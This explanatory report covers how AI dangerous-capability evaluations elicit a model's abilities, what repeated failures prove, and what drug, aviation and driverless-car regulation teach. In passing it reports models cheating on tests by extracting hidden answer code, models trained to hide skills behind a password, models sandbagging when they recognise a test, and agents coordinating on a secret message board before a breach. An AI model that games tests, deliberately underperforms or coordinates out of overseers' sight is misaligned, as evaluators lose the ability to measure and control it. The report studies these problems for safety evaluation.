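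A score describes a model together with a scaffold, a budget and a number of tries. It is a lower bound on capability, because it shows that the model can do at least this much with that much help. A particular user may still get less, for instance if the tester told the model which answers were right and the user has no way of knowing. Astra's two scores can both be correct because they describe different setups. It scored 62.7 percent with its own notes and 99.9 percent when it could also keep its reasoning.

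The braking standard similarly limits the force on the pedal to 500 newtons. That limit makes sense because drivers' leg strength is limited and doesn't change much from year to year. A token budget can't be justified in the same way, because attackers can use as many tokens as they can afford, and they can afford more as prices fall. A developer that tells an official its model fails at some task should at least say how many tokens and attempts the model had, and whether its success rate on related tasks was still rising when testing stopped.

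## How do evaluators look for the limit of a model's abilities, and what does a failed attempt prove?

Nobody can test a model with every possible prompt, tool and token budget. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model can do something that would enable serious harm. Evaluators try to get the model's best performance in the time they have, and then have to judge how much better somebody else could make it perform.

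### One evaluation, step by step

Suppose a government institute wants to know whether a new model could help a criminal with little training break into a company's network. This example is invented, but the steps follow published guidance. The institute first considers who the attacker is. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* explained in July 2025 that attackers differ in their skill at getting the most out of a model, their knowledge of the field and the computing power they have. An amateur would probably have to use the product as sold, while a hostile government might steal the weights and retrain the model. The institute would therefore have to try much harder to draw out the model's abilities before it could rule out that the model would help a hostile government.

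Evaluators can't attack a real company, so they choose proxy tasks, which are harmless exercises that need similar skills. In a typical one, the model must break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Evaluators then divide the tasks into groups. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links nine countries and the EU, suggests using two to five tasks for first experiments, 70 to 80 percent for tuning the prompt and settings, and the remaining 20 to 30 percent only for the final result. Otherwise evaluators may tune a prompt until it works on those tasks, then overestimate how well it works on others. The network considers tuning and testing on the same tasks one of the most common and consequential mistakes.

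The institute also needs a version of the model that will not refuse. A refusal is evidence of what the model tends to do rather than what it can do, and an attacker may find a way around it. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the finished model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. According to the network, some hosts run models in a weakened form, so evaluators who rent a model from another company should compare their early results with the developer's own.

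Evaluators next set the tools and the token budget. In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) asks them to provide the best scaffold they can, which should at least let the model write out its reasoning, use a command line, see the results and keep track of a long task. UK AISI also suggests having several copies of the model criticise each other's work. Its researchers first run a plain set-up as a baseline, then try changes in a small pilot study. They report which changes helped and which did not, so that colleagues don't repeat the experiments.

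Evaluators with enough access can also fine-tune the model. *The Elicitation Game* compares fine-tuning with other techniques for bringing out a hidden skill. The researchers knew the skill was there because they had trained the models to conceal it unless the prompt contained a password. The paper reports that, without the password, better prompts recovered the skill on multiple-choice questions, but steering the model's internal activations did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning worked on the models designed to be hardest to unlock. Combining techniques seemed to help, and the researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever possible.

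This result matters for outside testers, who often cannot fine-tune. METR does not list fine-tuning among the kinds of access that OpenAI gave it for GPT-5.6 Sol. Fine-tuning also needs examples of success. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that nobody can supply such examples for a skill that no human has, such as finding a type of security flaw that nobody has discovered.

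### Reading the failures

After the runs, the evaluators read the transcripts, which record what the model wrote and did. In October 2025, UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* described a study of 6,390 attempts at 71 hacking exercises by agents built on nine models. Many of the transcripts were as long as a novel. One agent refused the task in 10 percent of its attempts, and another set off the provider's filter for forbidden requests in 30 percent. Several often gave up on difficult tasks, and in about 30 percent of their messages they claimed that the task was unsolvable with the information provided. Two agents used a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although they were instructed to use one in every turn.

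A pass rate that counts blocked attempts as failures can understate a model's ability. If a filter blocks 30 percent of attempts at random and the model succeeds in 20 percent of all attempts, it succeeds in about 29 percent of those that run. An attacker who gets past the filter would see the higher success rate.

METR's guidelines tell evaluators how to treat different causes of failure:

| Kind of failure | Example | What the evaluator does |
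|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The scaffold cuts off the instructions, or the model refuses on ethical grounds | Fixes it and runs the task again, or counts the run as a success |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Tries to fix it on the practice tasks, but lets it stand in the final test |
| Trade-off | The model checks its work so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Either treats it as spurious, or tries to fix it on the practice tasks and accepts what remains |

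These categories leave room for argument. An agent that declares a task unsolvable may be giving up too easily, which METR would count as spurious, or it may be unable to continue. A developer that wants a low score has a reason to call the failure genuine. METR therefore wants a third party to be able to check each failed run against a written reason for the failure. It also treats a drop in the total score after evaluators exclude or repeat runs as a sign that somebody is gaming the test.

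Even a careful team will miss some improvements, so the institute needs a safety margin between the measured result and the level it treats as unacceptable. Suppose it measures a time horizon of 2 hours and treats 8 hours as unacceptable. That fourfold margin could be too small, because a larger token budget alone raised one model's time horizon sixfold in UK AISI's hacking tests.

Finally, METR wants the evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and that, in their judgement, their margin is sufficient. It suggests checking these declarations later by asking another team to beat the score. This would be useful because, over time, it would show which teams regularly underestimate models. In 2024, however, METR had not yet done a full evaluation this way, and it described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses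 only".

### Abilities that nobody listed

The institute in this example started with a threat someone had already thought of. To find other abilities, evaluators would need a more open-ended search. They could give the model to specialists in many fields without a set task and let them follow up anything surprising. They could also look through records of ordinary use for things nobody had asked the model to do. Such a search might turn something up because, as Barnett and Thiergart suggest, a language model also trained on genetic data might notice biological threats that humans miss.

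Transcripts are a natural place to look, but they are so long that evaluators tend to automate the search. The international network recommends using language models to scan transcripts for specific behaviours, such as cheating. These scanners can miss behaviours they weren't told to look for, just as an evaluation based on a list of threats can miss threats that aren't on it. OpenAI had records of its agents' secret message board weeks before anyone in charge understood the messages.

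Commitments to open-ended searches seem to be rare. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) summarises the standard process in the safety plans of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The developer names the threats, designs proxy tasks for them, tries to get the model to do the tasks, and acts if the model succeeds. None of these steps requires anyone to look for an ability outside the list. Under the network's guide, evaluators should likewise define precisely what they are measuring before they begin. This helps produce a clear result, but it does not help them notice abilities they had not thought to test for.

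An open-ended search also has no pass mark and no obvious stopping point. A developer cannot guarantee that it will find every ability, but it could promise a set amount of effort, such as 2,000 hours of work by specialists who choose their own questions. An official could then check whether the developer had kept that promise.

### What 300 failures prove

When a model breaks into the practice computer, evaluators learn that it can do so with that set-up, but from a failure they learn only that this attempt failed. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5 percent of one type of software flaw in an early benchmark. After other researchers built a better scaffold, it exploited 71 percent on a single attempt. The first result was a correct lower bound on the model's ability, but it was far below the limit.

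Repeated failures do provide some evidence. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, as before. An evaluator who has seen nothing but failures can ask how large p could be before such a run became implausible. By convention, that means a chance of 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives

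n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

The statistical "rule of three" puts the 95 percent upper limit on the success rate at about 1 percent after 300 failures and no successes. The true rate may be zero, but it could also be 1 percent, which would mean about 10,000 successes in a million attempts.

The table shows how slowly the limit falls. It uses the exact equation because the approximation is poor for small numbers. The costs assume $10 per run, about the average UK AISI paid for hacking runs capped at 50 million tokens.

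| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper limit on the success rate | Successes this would allow in a million uses | Cost of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 390,000 | $60 |
| 30 | 10% | 95,000 | $300 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | $3,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | $30,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 | $30 million |

Safety researchers had already met this problem with self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, asked how far such cars would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. The American rate was about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

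Running a model 300 times is much cheaper than driving 275 million miles, but the result is harder to interpret. A car company can test its cars on the same kinds of roads its customers will use, while evaluators have no similar supply of typical cyberattacks to sample. Barnett and Thiergart note that if a model answers 60 percent of the questions in a standard test, evaluators can expect it to answer about the same share of other questions from the same set, but real tasks do not come from that set.

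A set of 300 failed runs may provide far fewer than 300 separate pieces of evidence if it repeats the same few tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An evaluator could collect 300 failures by running each of ten tasks 30 times. If success depends almost entirely on the task, those runs are closer to ten trials than to 300. Ten failures in ten trials would put the upper limit on the share of similar tasks that the model can do at 26 percent.

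The limit also applies only to the set-up that was tested. If all 300 failures came from runs of 2.5 million tokens, the calculation puts no limit on the model's success rate with 50 million, or with a scaffold that somebody writes next year. Criminals can also try a thousand companies and concentrate on the one with the weakest defences, so the model's average success rate may matter less than its success rate against the easiest target.

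### The assumptions behind a reassuring result

A failed test can show that an existing model is safe only if three other conditions hold, according to *Declare and Justify*, a paper by Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from AI. Evaluators must have thought of all the relevant threats and adequately brought out the model's abilities, and their proxy tasks must be a good measure of the dangerous tasks.

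The Hugging Face breach is a clear counterexample to the assumption about threats, because OpenAI had not anticipated that hundreds of agents would pool what they learned. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators may be able to anticipate everything that human criminals would try, though this becomes difficult when the criminals work for a government. They are less hopeful about anticipating what models would try when acting on their own, since a model may notice an opportunity that no human would.

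Failure at the proxy tasks supports a claim of safety only if success at them is necessary for success at the dangerous task. Suppose the model fails every exercise in breaking into a practice computer. It may still be good at writing emails that trick an employee into revealing a password, which a criminal can use to enter the network. The exercises would have measured one route accurately but missed the easier one. The assumption that success at the proxy tasks is necessary is probably safest where specialists agree that there is only one practical route, which is seldom true of hacking.

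Whether elicitation was adequate depends on whom the evaluators need to match. For misuse, they need only get at least as much out of the model as an attacker could. They can do this if they can fine-tune an unrestricted model while the public gets only monitored access, but they lose this advantage if somebody steals or publishes the weights. Barnett and Thiergart expect evaluators to outdo amateurs but perhaps not governments, and they consider it extremely likely that evaluations in 2024 either missed important threats or failed to bring out some abilities.

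Evaluators need stronger evidence when the risk comes from a model acting on its own. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* distinguishes between using elicitation to set an upper bound on what a human attacker could achieve with a model and using it to set an upper bound on what the model might do if something in real use triggers dangerous behaviour. An evaluator who imitates attackers well has evidence only about what attackers could achieve. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently, or deliberately do worse than they could.

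Barnett and Thiergart's case against upper bounds is strongest for autonomous models and for attackers with nearly unlimited resources. An institute could test a narrower claim, such as that amateurs with a week and $1,000 cannot use the product to break into a well-defended network. It would recruit amateurs, give them the time, the money and the product, and see whether they break in. The result would still have a margin of error, but the institute would not have to find the model's absolute limit.

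Developers also test today's models to judge whether it is safe to train the next one. They look for precursors, which are milder skills that should appear before a dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart identify seven assumptions behind this practice. They think the most feasible is that evaluators can track everything that makes models more capable, provided that developers report it honestly. Tracking total training compute would not be enough, because an official who tracked only that would have missed a speedup at Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks investigating the company's research and reported on November 5, 2026, that Anthropic's models were improving roughly twice as fast as a year earlier. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the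 acceleration to the company's own use of AI.

| Assumption about the next model | Barnett and Thiergart's view in 2024 | Relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators have thought of every new threat | Not yet possible for misuse, not feasible for autonomous models | OpenAI did not foresee its agents' collaboration |
| The tasks measure the precursors well | As difficult as for existing models | An exam on computer security can be predictable without measuring exploit-writing |
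| Precursors must come first | Plausible in some cases, but not rigorously justified | Some skills appear suddenly, and chance affects the size of model at which they appear |
| Evaluators bring out the precursors adequately | As difficult as for existing models | A larger token budget raised one model's time horizon sixfold |
| The gap between precursor and danger is long enough | Cannot be robustly justified | Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 2 working Firefox exploits and Claude Mythos Preview wrote 181 |
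| Evaluators track everything that raises ability | May be feasible | Training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration |
| Forecasts are accurate | No track record | Two models scored well above UK AISI's hacking trend |

The Firefox result shows how little time can pass between a warning sign and the next model. The two exploits by Opus 4.6 might have served as a warning, but Anthropic released that model in February 2026, and its staff were widely using an early version of Mythos Preview before the end of the month. If a rule had required the company to stop and prepare after seeing this precursor, it would have had less than a month to do so, even if somebody had run the test immediately.

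Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify these assumptions, and to halt development if outside experts find the justifications inadequate. They still favour running evaluations in the meantime. They believe many of the assumptions cannot currently be justified, so a strict version of their rule would immediately stop the most advanced projects. People who consider catastrophe unlikely will think that far too drastic. But a developer could publish its assumptions without accepting the halt, and officials would then know what a favourable test result depended on.

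### When the tests run out

Evaluators can locate a model's limit only if they have tasks beyond it. METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve that relates the model's chance of success on a task to the time a human expert needs for it, then finding the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. As Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, this requires easy tasks the model can do and hard ones it can't. If the model solves nearly every task, there is very little evidence of where the curve crosses 50 percent.

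METR's January 2026 suite has 228 tasks, 31 of which take eight hours or longer (METR, 2026). A month later, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but Lee notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. A regulator could not have used the suite to tell whether a model exceeded a 40-hour threshold.

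METR has since added harder tasks. Its update of November 20, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some of the new tasks would take humans far longer than the old ones, and others are more open-ended. The longer tasks are expensive to prepare because METR pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks to learn how long they take, and each attempt at a task of several weeks would require several weeks' pay.

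METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The cheating made the model's time horizon hard to measure. METR calculated it in three ways but did not consider any of the results robust enough to accept.

| How METR counts the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
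|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As success | more than 270 hours | not reported |
| Leaves those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

The top of the last interval is more than five years of full-time work. The estimate became so uncertain because leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data on several of the long tasks, which were the informative ones. None of the three methods is obviously right. A model that steals the answer has not shown that it can do the software task, though it may well be able to. It has also shown some skill at breaking into the test environment, which an evaluator of hacking would want to record as a success.

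METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. This was a reasonable judgement, but the scores came from the company under evaluation, and the trend supported the conclusion only if the new model had not departed from it.

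Evaluators also have limited time and money. METR runs each task six times. In theory the whole suite takes about a day, but breakdowns and checks for cheating stretch this to at least one or two weeks. For its preliminary evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had access to the model for 10 business days and used five tasks. METR's tracker listed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 among the models without a time horizon, and METR warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models.

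METR has about 30 staff. It takes no money from the major AI companies but receives free computing credits from them, according to *How do you measure an AI boom?* in The Indian Express. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary on Opus 5.5. METR reports that OpenAI's review did not change METR's conclusions, but cautions that the public should not rely on such an evaluation as formal oversight. The international network says it is still an open question which steps evaluators should put first when they cannot do them all.

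During its 11-week investigation of Anthropic, METR had the time and access to interview employees and learn about unreleased models. It could have done neither by sending prompts to a finished product for two weeks. But an investigation of that length would be hard to repeat for every release, because a developer that ships a new model every two months would release the next one before the report on the last was ready.

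### When a good score overstates the danger

Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, for example when the model cheats. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests frontier models, and other evaluators found that agents can use their tools to cheat. CAISI then built software to search its old transcripts for cheating. Evaluators therefore need to check how a model succeeded at a task before they treat the success as proof of an ability.

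Tests also tend to be tidier than real work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear goals so that a computer can score them. METR acknowledges that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and according to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

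Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the tasks are so contrived that it is hard to say what the results mean. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares benchmark forecasts with records of how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He concludes that the real research tasks models can complete are far shorter than those forecasts suggest, and that their length is growing more slowly. These objections are a good reason not to treat a 12-hour time horizon as 12 hours of a professional's ordinary work. They are weaker for hacking, where a computer can often check the result and an attacker may need to succeed only once.

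The clearest example comes from biology, where language models do well on written tests of laboratory knowledge. Those results suggest that the models could help an untrained person do dangerous work. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet. Both attempted laboratory tasks of the kind needed to produce a virus. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet-only group.

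Those percentages correspond to 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76, which is too few to show either that AI lowered the completion rate or that it was useless. A rough 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points worse with AI to about 6 points better, and a 6-point improvement would nearly double the completion rate. The group with AI also had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, although the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

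The trial still weakens the inference that a model with a high test score can make an amateur dangerous. A person who knows every step of a procedure may still contaminate a sample, and a written test does not measure that kind of practical skill. An evaluator who had only the models' test scores would probably have predicted a larger effect. But such trials are slow. This one took place in the summer of 2025, and by the time its results appeared in early 2026, the leading developers had released more capable models.

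## How have regulators approved other products that were not fully understood?

Regulators have approved medicines without knowing how they work, and flight software without being able to measure how rarely it fails. They relied mainly on trials for a stated use when approving drugs, and mainly on control over how engineers wrote the code when approving flight software. New international rules on driverless cars also require makers to keep monitoring the cars on the road. Each method depends on features of the product that a general-purpose AI model may not have.

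### Drugs: trials for a stated use

Since 1962, US law has required a drug maker to provide "substantial evidence", from adequate and well-controlled studies, that its drug works for the disease, dose and patients named on its label. The maker need not know how the drug works, although the FDA does require makers of high-risk devices to describe their principles of operation. If nobody knows a drug's mechanism, federal rules require the maker to state that in the labelling.

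The FDA approved lithium for mania in 1970, and current labels still list its mechanism as unknown. A toxic dose is not much larger than an effective one, so doctors measure the concentration of lithium in the patient's blood and adjust the dose. Trials and experience have linked this single measurement to both benefit and harm, so doctors can use it without being able to explain the link.

Drug trials are informative because the patients in them resemble the people who will later take the drug, and because treatment involves no adversary looking for the most harmful dose. Testers of a general-purpose model cannot sample its future uses in the same way, and some users will look for the most harmful ones. Unlike a drug, a model can also become more capable after release when someone writes better software for it.

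Even so, trials miss problems. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) tracked 222 new drugs and biologics (medicines made from living organisms) that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. It counted safety withdrawals, FDA safety communications, and new boxed warnings, the most prominent kind on a US label. Seventy-one of the products (32 percent) had at least one of these, and the first came a median of 4.2 years after approval. Companies withdrew only three products, so the usual result was a change in how doctors used a drug.

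Cancer drugs approved early on preliminary evidence seem to need more correction. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports that 36 of the 52 such drugs the FDA approved from 2011 to 2020 (69 percent) had a later safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. This figure isn't comparable with Downing's 32 percent because it includes routine additions to the label's warnings. Only 6 of the 52 drugs got a new boxed warning.

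The FDA expects to keep learning about products after it approves them. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* reports that the agency required further study of 97 of the 110 new drugs and biologics it approved from 2009 to 2012. Often these requirements did not call for new clinical studies. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* found that 37 of the same 110 products had no requirement or commitment for such studies, so at least 24 of the 97 had requirements only of other kinds.

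This surveillance is slow by the standards of AI. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a review of treatments for acute injuries, cites a finding that only half of all new boxed warnings came within seven years of a drug's introduction. Frontier developers usually replace a model within about a year. Harm from a drug is also easier to trace, because a doctor generally knows what a patient has been taking, while the victim of a cyberattack may not know which model, if any, the attacker used. One advantage AI developers have over drug companies is that they can switch off a model they host within minutes, but they cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

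### The case for an FDA for AI

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist and historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell concluded that simply copying the drug approval system would suit frontier AI poorly. The product is hard to define, and regulators cannot sensibly assign probabilities to some of its harms. The risks can also spread from one place to another, and several organisations may share the work of building, adapting and deploying one model. Carpenter and Ezell did not reject approval altogether, and thought that better testing and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could overcome some of these problems.

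The comparison is more persuasive when applied to the FDA's role before a drug goes on sale. A company needs the agency's permission to give a new drug to its first volunteers. It then typically tests the drug on 20 to 100 people, then up to several hundred, then a few thousand, and the FDA can stop the trials at any stage. Mark and Scher argue that a similar sequence for AI would keep developers in contact with the regulator throughout development and so reduce surprises after approval. It would also partly answer METR's complaint that a check before sale comes too late. Under staged review, OpenAI might have needed permission before it ran large numbers of the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

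Drug companies test on animals before they test on people. This first step is harder for AI developers to copy, because the nearest equivalent for a frontier model is a smaller model, which may lack the ability that the test needs to detect.

A second argument for the comparison is that approval rules make companies produce evidence they would not otherwise gather. Before 1962, American drug makers had to show that a drug was safe but not that it worked. When Congress began requiring proof of effectiveness too, the FDA had to review thousands of drugs already on sale. By 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, and it did not need a theory of how the drugs worked to do so. Similarly, a developer that had to show how its model performed with 50 million tokens, or after fine-tuning, would have to run those tests.

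Salvador (2024), who argues for approval regulation of frontier AI in *Certified Safe*, notes that the FDA had also approved more than 800 medical devices that use machine learning. A device that looks for strokes in brain scans may be as hard to explain as a language model, but because it has a stated use, its maker can test it on scans from typical patients.

Supporters can fairly add that a drug's stated use does not bind doctors, who may legally prescribe an approved drug for something else. Radley and colleagues estimated in 2006 that such prescribing accounted for about a fifth of the use of common drugs, mostly with little or no scientific support. Drug regulation therefore already allows a good deal of untested use, but a trained person has to write the prescription, whereas a chatbot's customers can put it to a new use without anyone's approval.

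The drug comparison shows that approval does not require a known mechanism, and it is a good argument for staged testing. It is a much weaker argument for a single approval that covers everything a model might do.

### Flight software: control over the process

Authorities want catastrophic failures of an aircraft system to be extraordinarily rare, on the order of one in a billion flight hours. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, explained why nobody can demonstrate such a rate for software by testing it. They took a system that may fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. If failures arrive at a constant rate, the average time to a failure is

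10 ÷ −ln(1 − 10^(−9)) ≈ 10^10 hours

A tester could expect to run the software for a long time before seeing one failure, even with many copies running at once.

| Copies on test | Expected wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

These figures are optimistic, because one failure is too few for a reliable estimate. The same arithmetic made it impractical to prove self-driving cars safe by driving them.

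One possible shortcut is to fix errors as they turn up, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the line. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate fell from 98 percent of inputs to 0.08 percent as programmers removed errors. According to the fitted line, the programmers would have to remove 23 errors to reach the target. Finding the last error alone would take about 340,000 years for a system that handles ten inputs a second.

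Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and have the versions vote on the output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, at least two fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, they found far more shared errors than independent failures would produce. A tester also could not easily check whether failures are independent in very reliable software. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, the versions fail together once in ten million hours, about 300 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. A tester would most likely see no joint failure in 100 years of testing.

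An AI developer could easily make the same mistake. Suppose a product has three safeguards, each of which misses one dangerous request in a hundred. If they fail independently, one dangerous request in a million gets past all three, but if the same unusual wording defeats all of them, as many as one in a hundred could.

Testing does work for less demanding reliability targets. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest", and Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system acts only once a month, and a tester can check each action in a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 16 days. A flight control system makes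 ten decisions a second, so testing it at that rate saves no time.

Butler and Finelli considered two alternatives, accepting a less demanding target or giving up on proving the target by experiment, and disliked both. Aviation authorities had largely chosen the second. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explained in guidance from 1988 that it was not feasible to assess how many errors remained in software after development and testing. Authorities therefore ask for evidence about how engineers produced the software. The current industry standard, DO-178C, sorts software into five levels by the harm its failure could cause. The highest level has 71 objectives, on matters such as reviews, tests and records, and the lowest has none. Engineers must trace the code to written requirements and the requirements to tests, and account for any code that no requirement calls for.

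Authorities accept these objectives even though meeting them does not establish a failure rate of one in a billion. They judge that disciplined work leaves few serious errors, and the safety record of airliners gives some support to that judgment.

The most valuable part of this method is hard to apply to a general-purpose model. An unplanned ability is rather like code that no requirement calls for. Engineers can find and delete such code in flight software, but nobody can trace a model's billions of weights back to a list of requirements. A regulator could still inspect how a developer's staff work, including how they choose training tasks, who reads the test results and how they respond to reports of odd behaviour.

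### The 737 MAX

Process control also depends on the maker's list of what could go wrong, because engineers have to work more carefully where a failure would be more serious. Boeing's 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in March 2017, shows that an error in that analysis can have serious consequences.

The Boeing 737 MAX had a new function called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to push the nose down if a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. In September 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested the unwanted movement in a simulator without simulating the faulty sensor that could cause it. A faulty sensor would also set off several alarms, so the pilots in the simulator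 had an easier task than a real crew would. According to a 2020 report by the transport committee of the US House of Representatives, one Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had considered the result catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the FAA.

Boeing also changed MCAS during development so that it worked at lower speeds and could move the tail about four times as far in one activation, based on a single sensor's reading. The Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but that key certification engineers did not. At OpenAI, news of the agents' message board likewise did not reach the people in charge before the Hugging Face breach.

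A bad sensor reading set off MCAS, a piece of Boeing flight-control software, on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. As far as investigators could tell, the software had done what its specification required. More testing against that specification would not have helped, because Boeing's specification was itself wrong.

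Surveillance didn't prevent the second crash either. After the first, the FAA told pilots what to do if the stabilizer on the tail moved without their command. The next month, it estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime without a fix, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. In December 2020, Congress tightened the rules on what manufacturers must disclose and restricted the FAA's power to delegate approval of critical features before checking the manufacturer's assumptions about pilots.

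Boeing knew what MCAS was for, which sensor it used and how far it could move the tail, and its error was in a few assumptions about people. The developer of a general-purpose AI model has no comparable description of its product, and its analysis has to cover far more uses. A regulator that relied on that analysis without checking it would probably be in a worse position than the FAA was.

The case is less discouraging about repairs. Investigators could identify the fault, and Boeing changed MCAS to compare readings from two sensors and limited how often it could activate. US airlines could fly the aircraft again from November 2020.

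### Automated driving: audits, tests and monitoring

A driverless car must respond to situations its maker never listed, so approving one is more like approving an AI model. In June 2026, the UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. They require the system to be free of unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. This standard needs considerable interpretation, unlike a 70-metre stopping distance.

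The rules require several kinds of evidence. An auditor first examines the manufacturer's safety management system, the procedures it uses to find and reduce risks from early design until the cars leave service. The manufacturer also submits a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its system is safe enough. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. A simulator can cover a great many situations but may represent them wrongly, so the manufacturer has to show that its simulator is credible. Track tests have real physics but cover only a few situations. Public roads are fully realistic, but dangerous events are rare there. The law firm Shoosmiths says in *UN automated driving regulation* that no single method is sufficient.

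After approval, the manufacturer must monitor and report on its vehicles' performance, and each vehicle must record safety-relevant data, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. His summary is reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

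One of the two versions of the rules is a regulation for countries that use type approval. It can enter into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, because the United Nations (2026), in a notice dated July 30, 2026, gave the countries concerned six months to object. More than a fifth of them would have to object to block it. UN News had expected the regulation to enter into force in about a month, which seems to have been wrong. The EU already had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

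The second version is a technical regulation that also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own cars. It has no direct effect on drivers or manufacturers. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country considers how much of the regulation to put into national law and explains why if it cannot do so. In the United States, NHTSA is collecting comments on voluntary guidance until July 2027.

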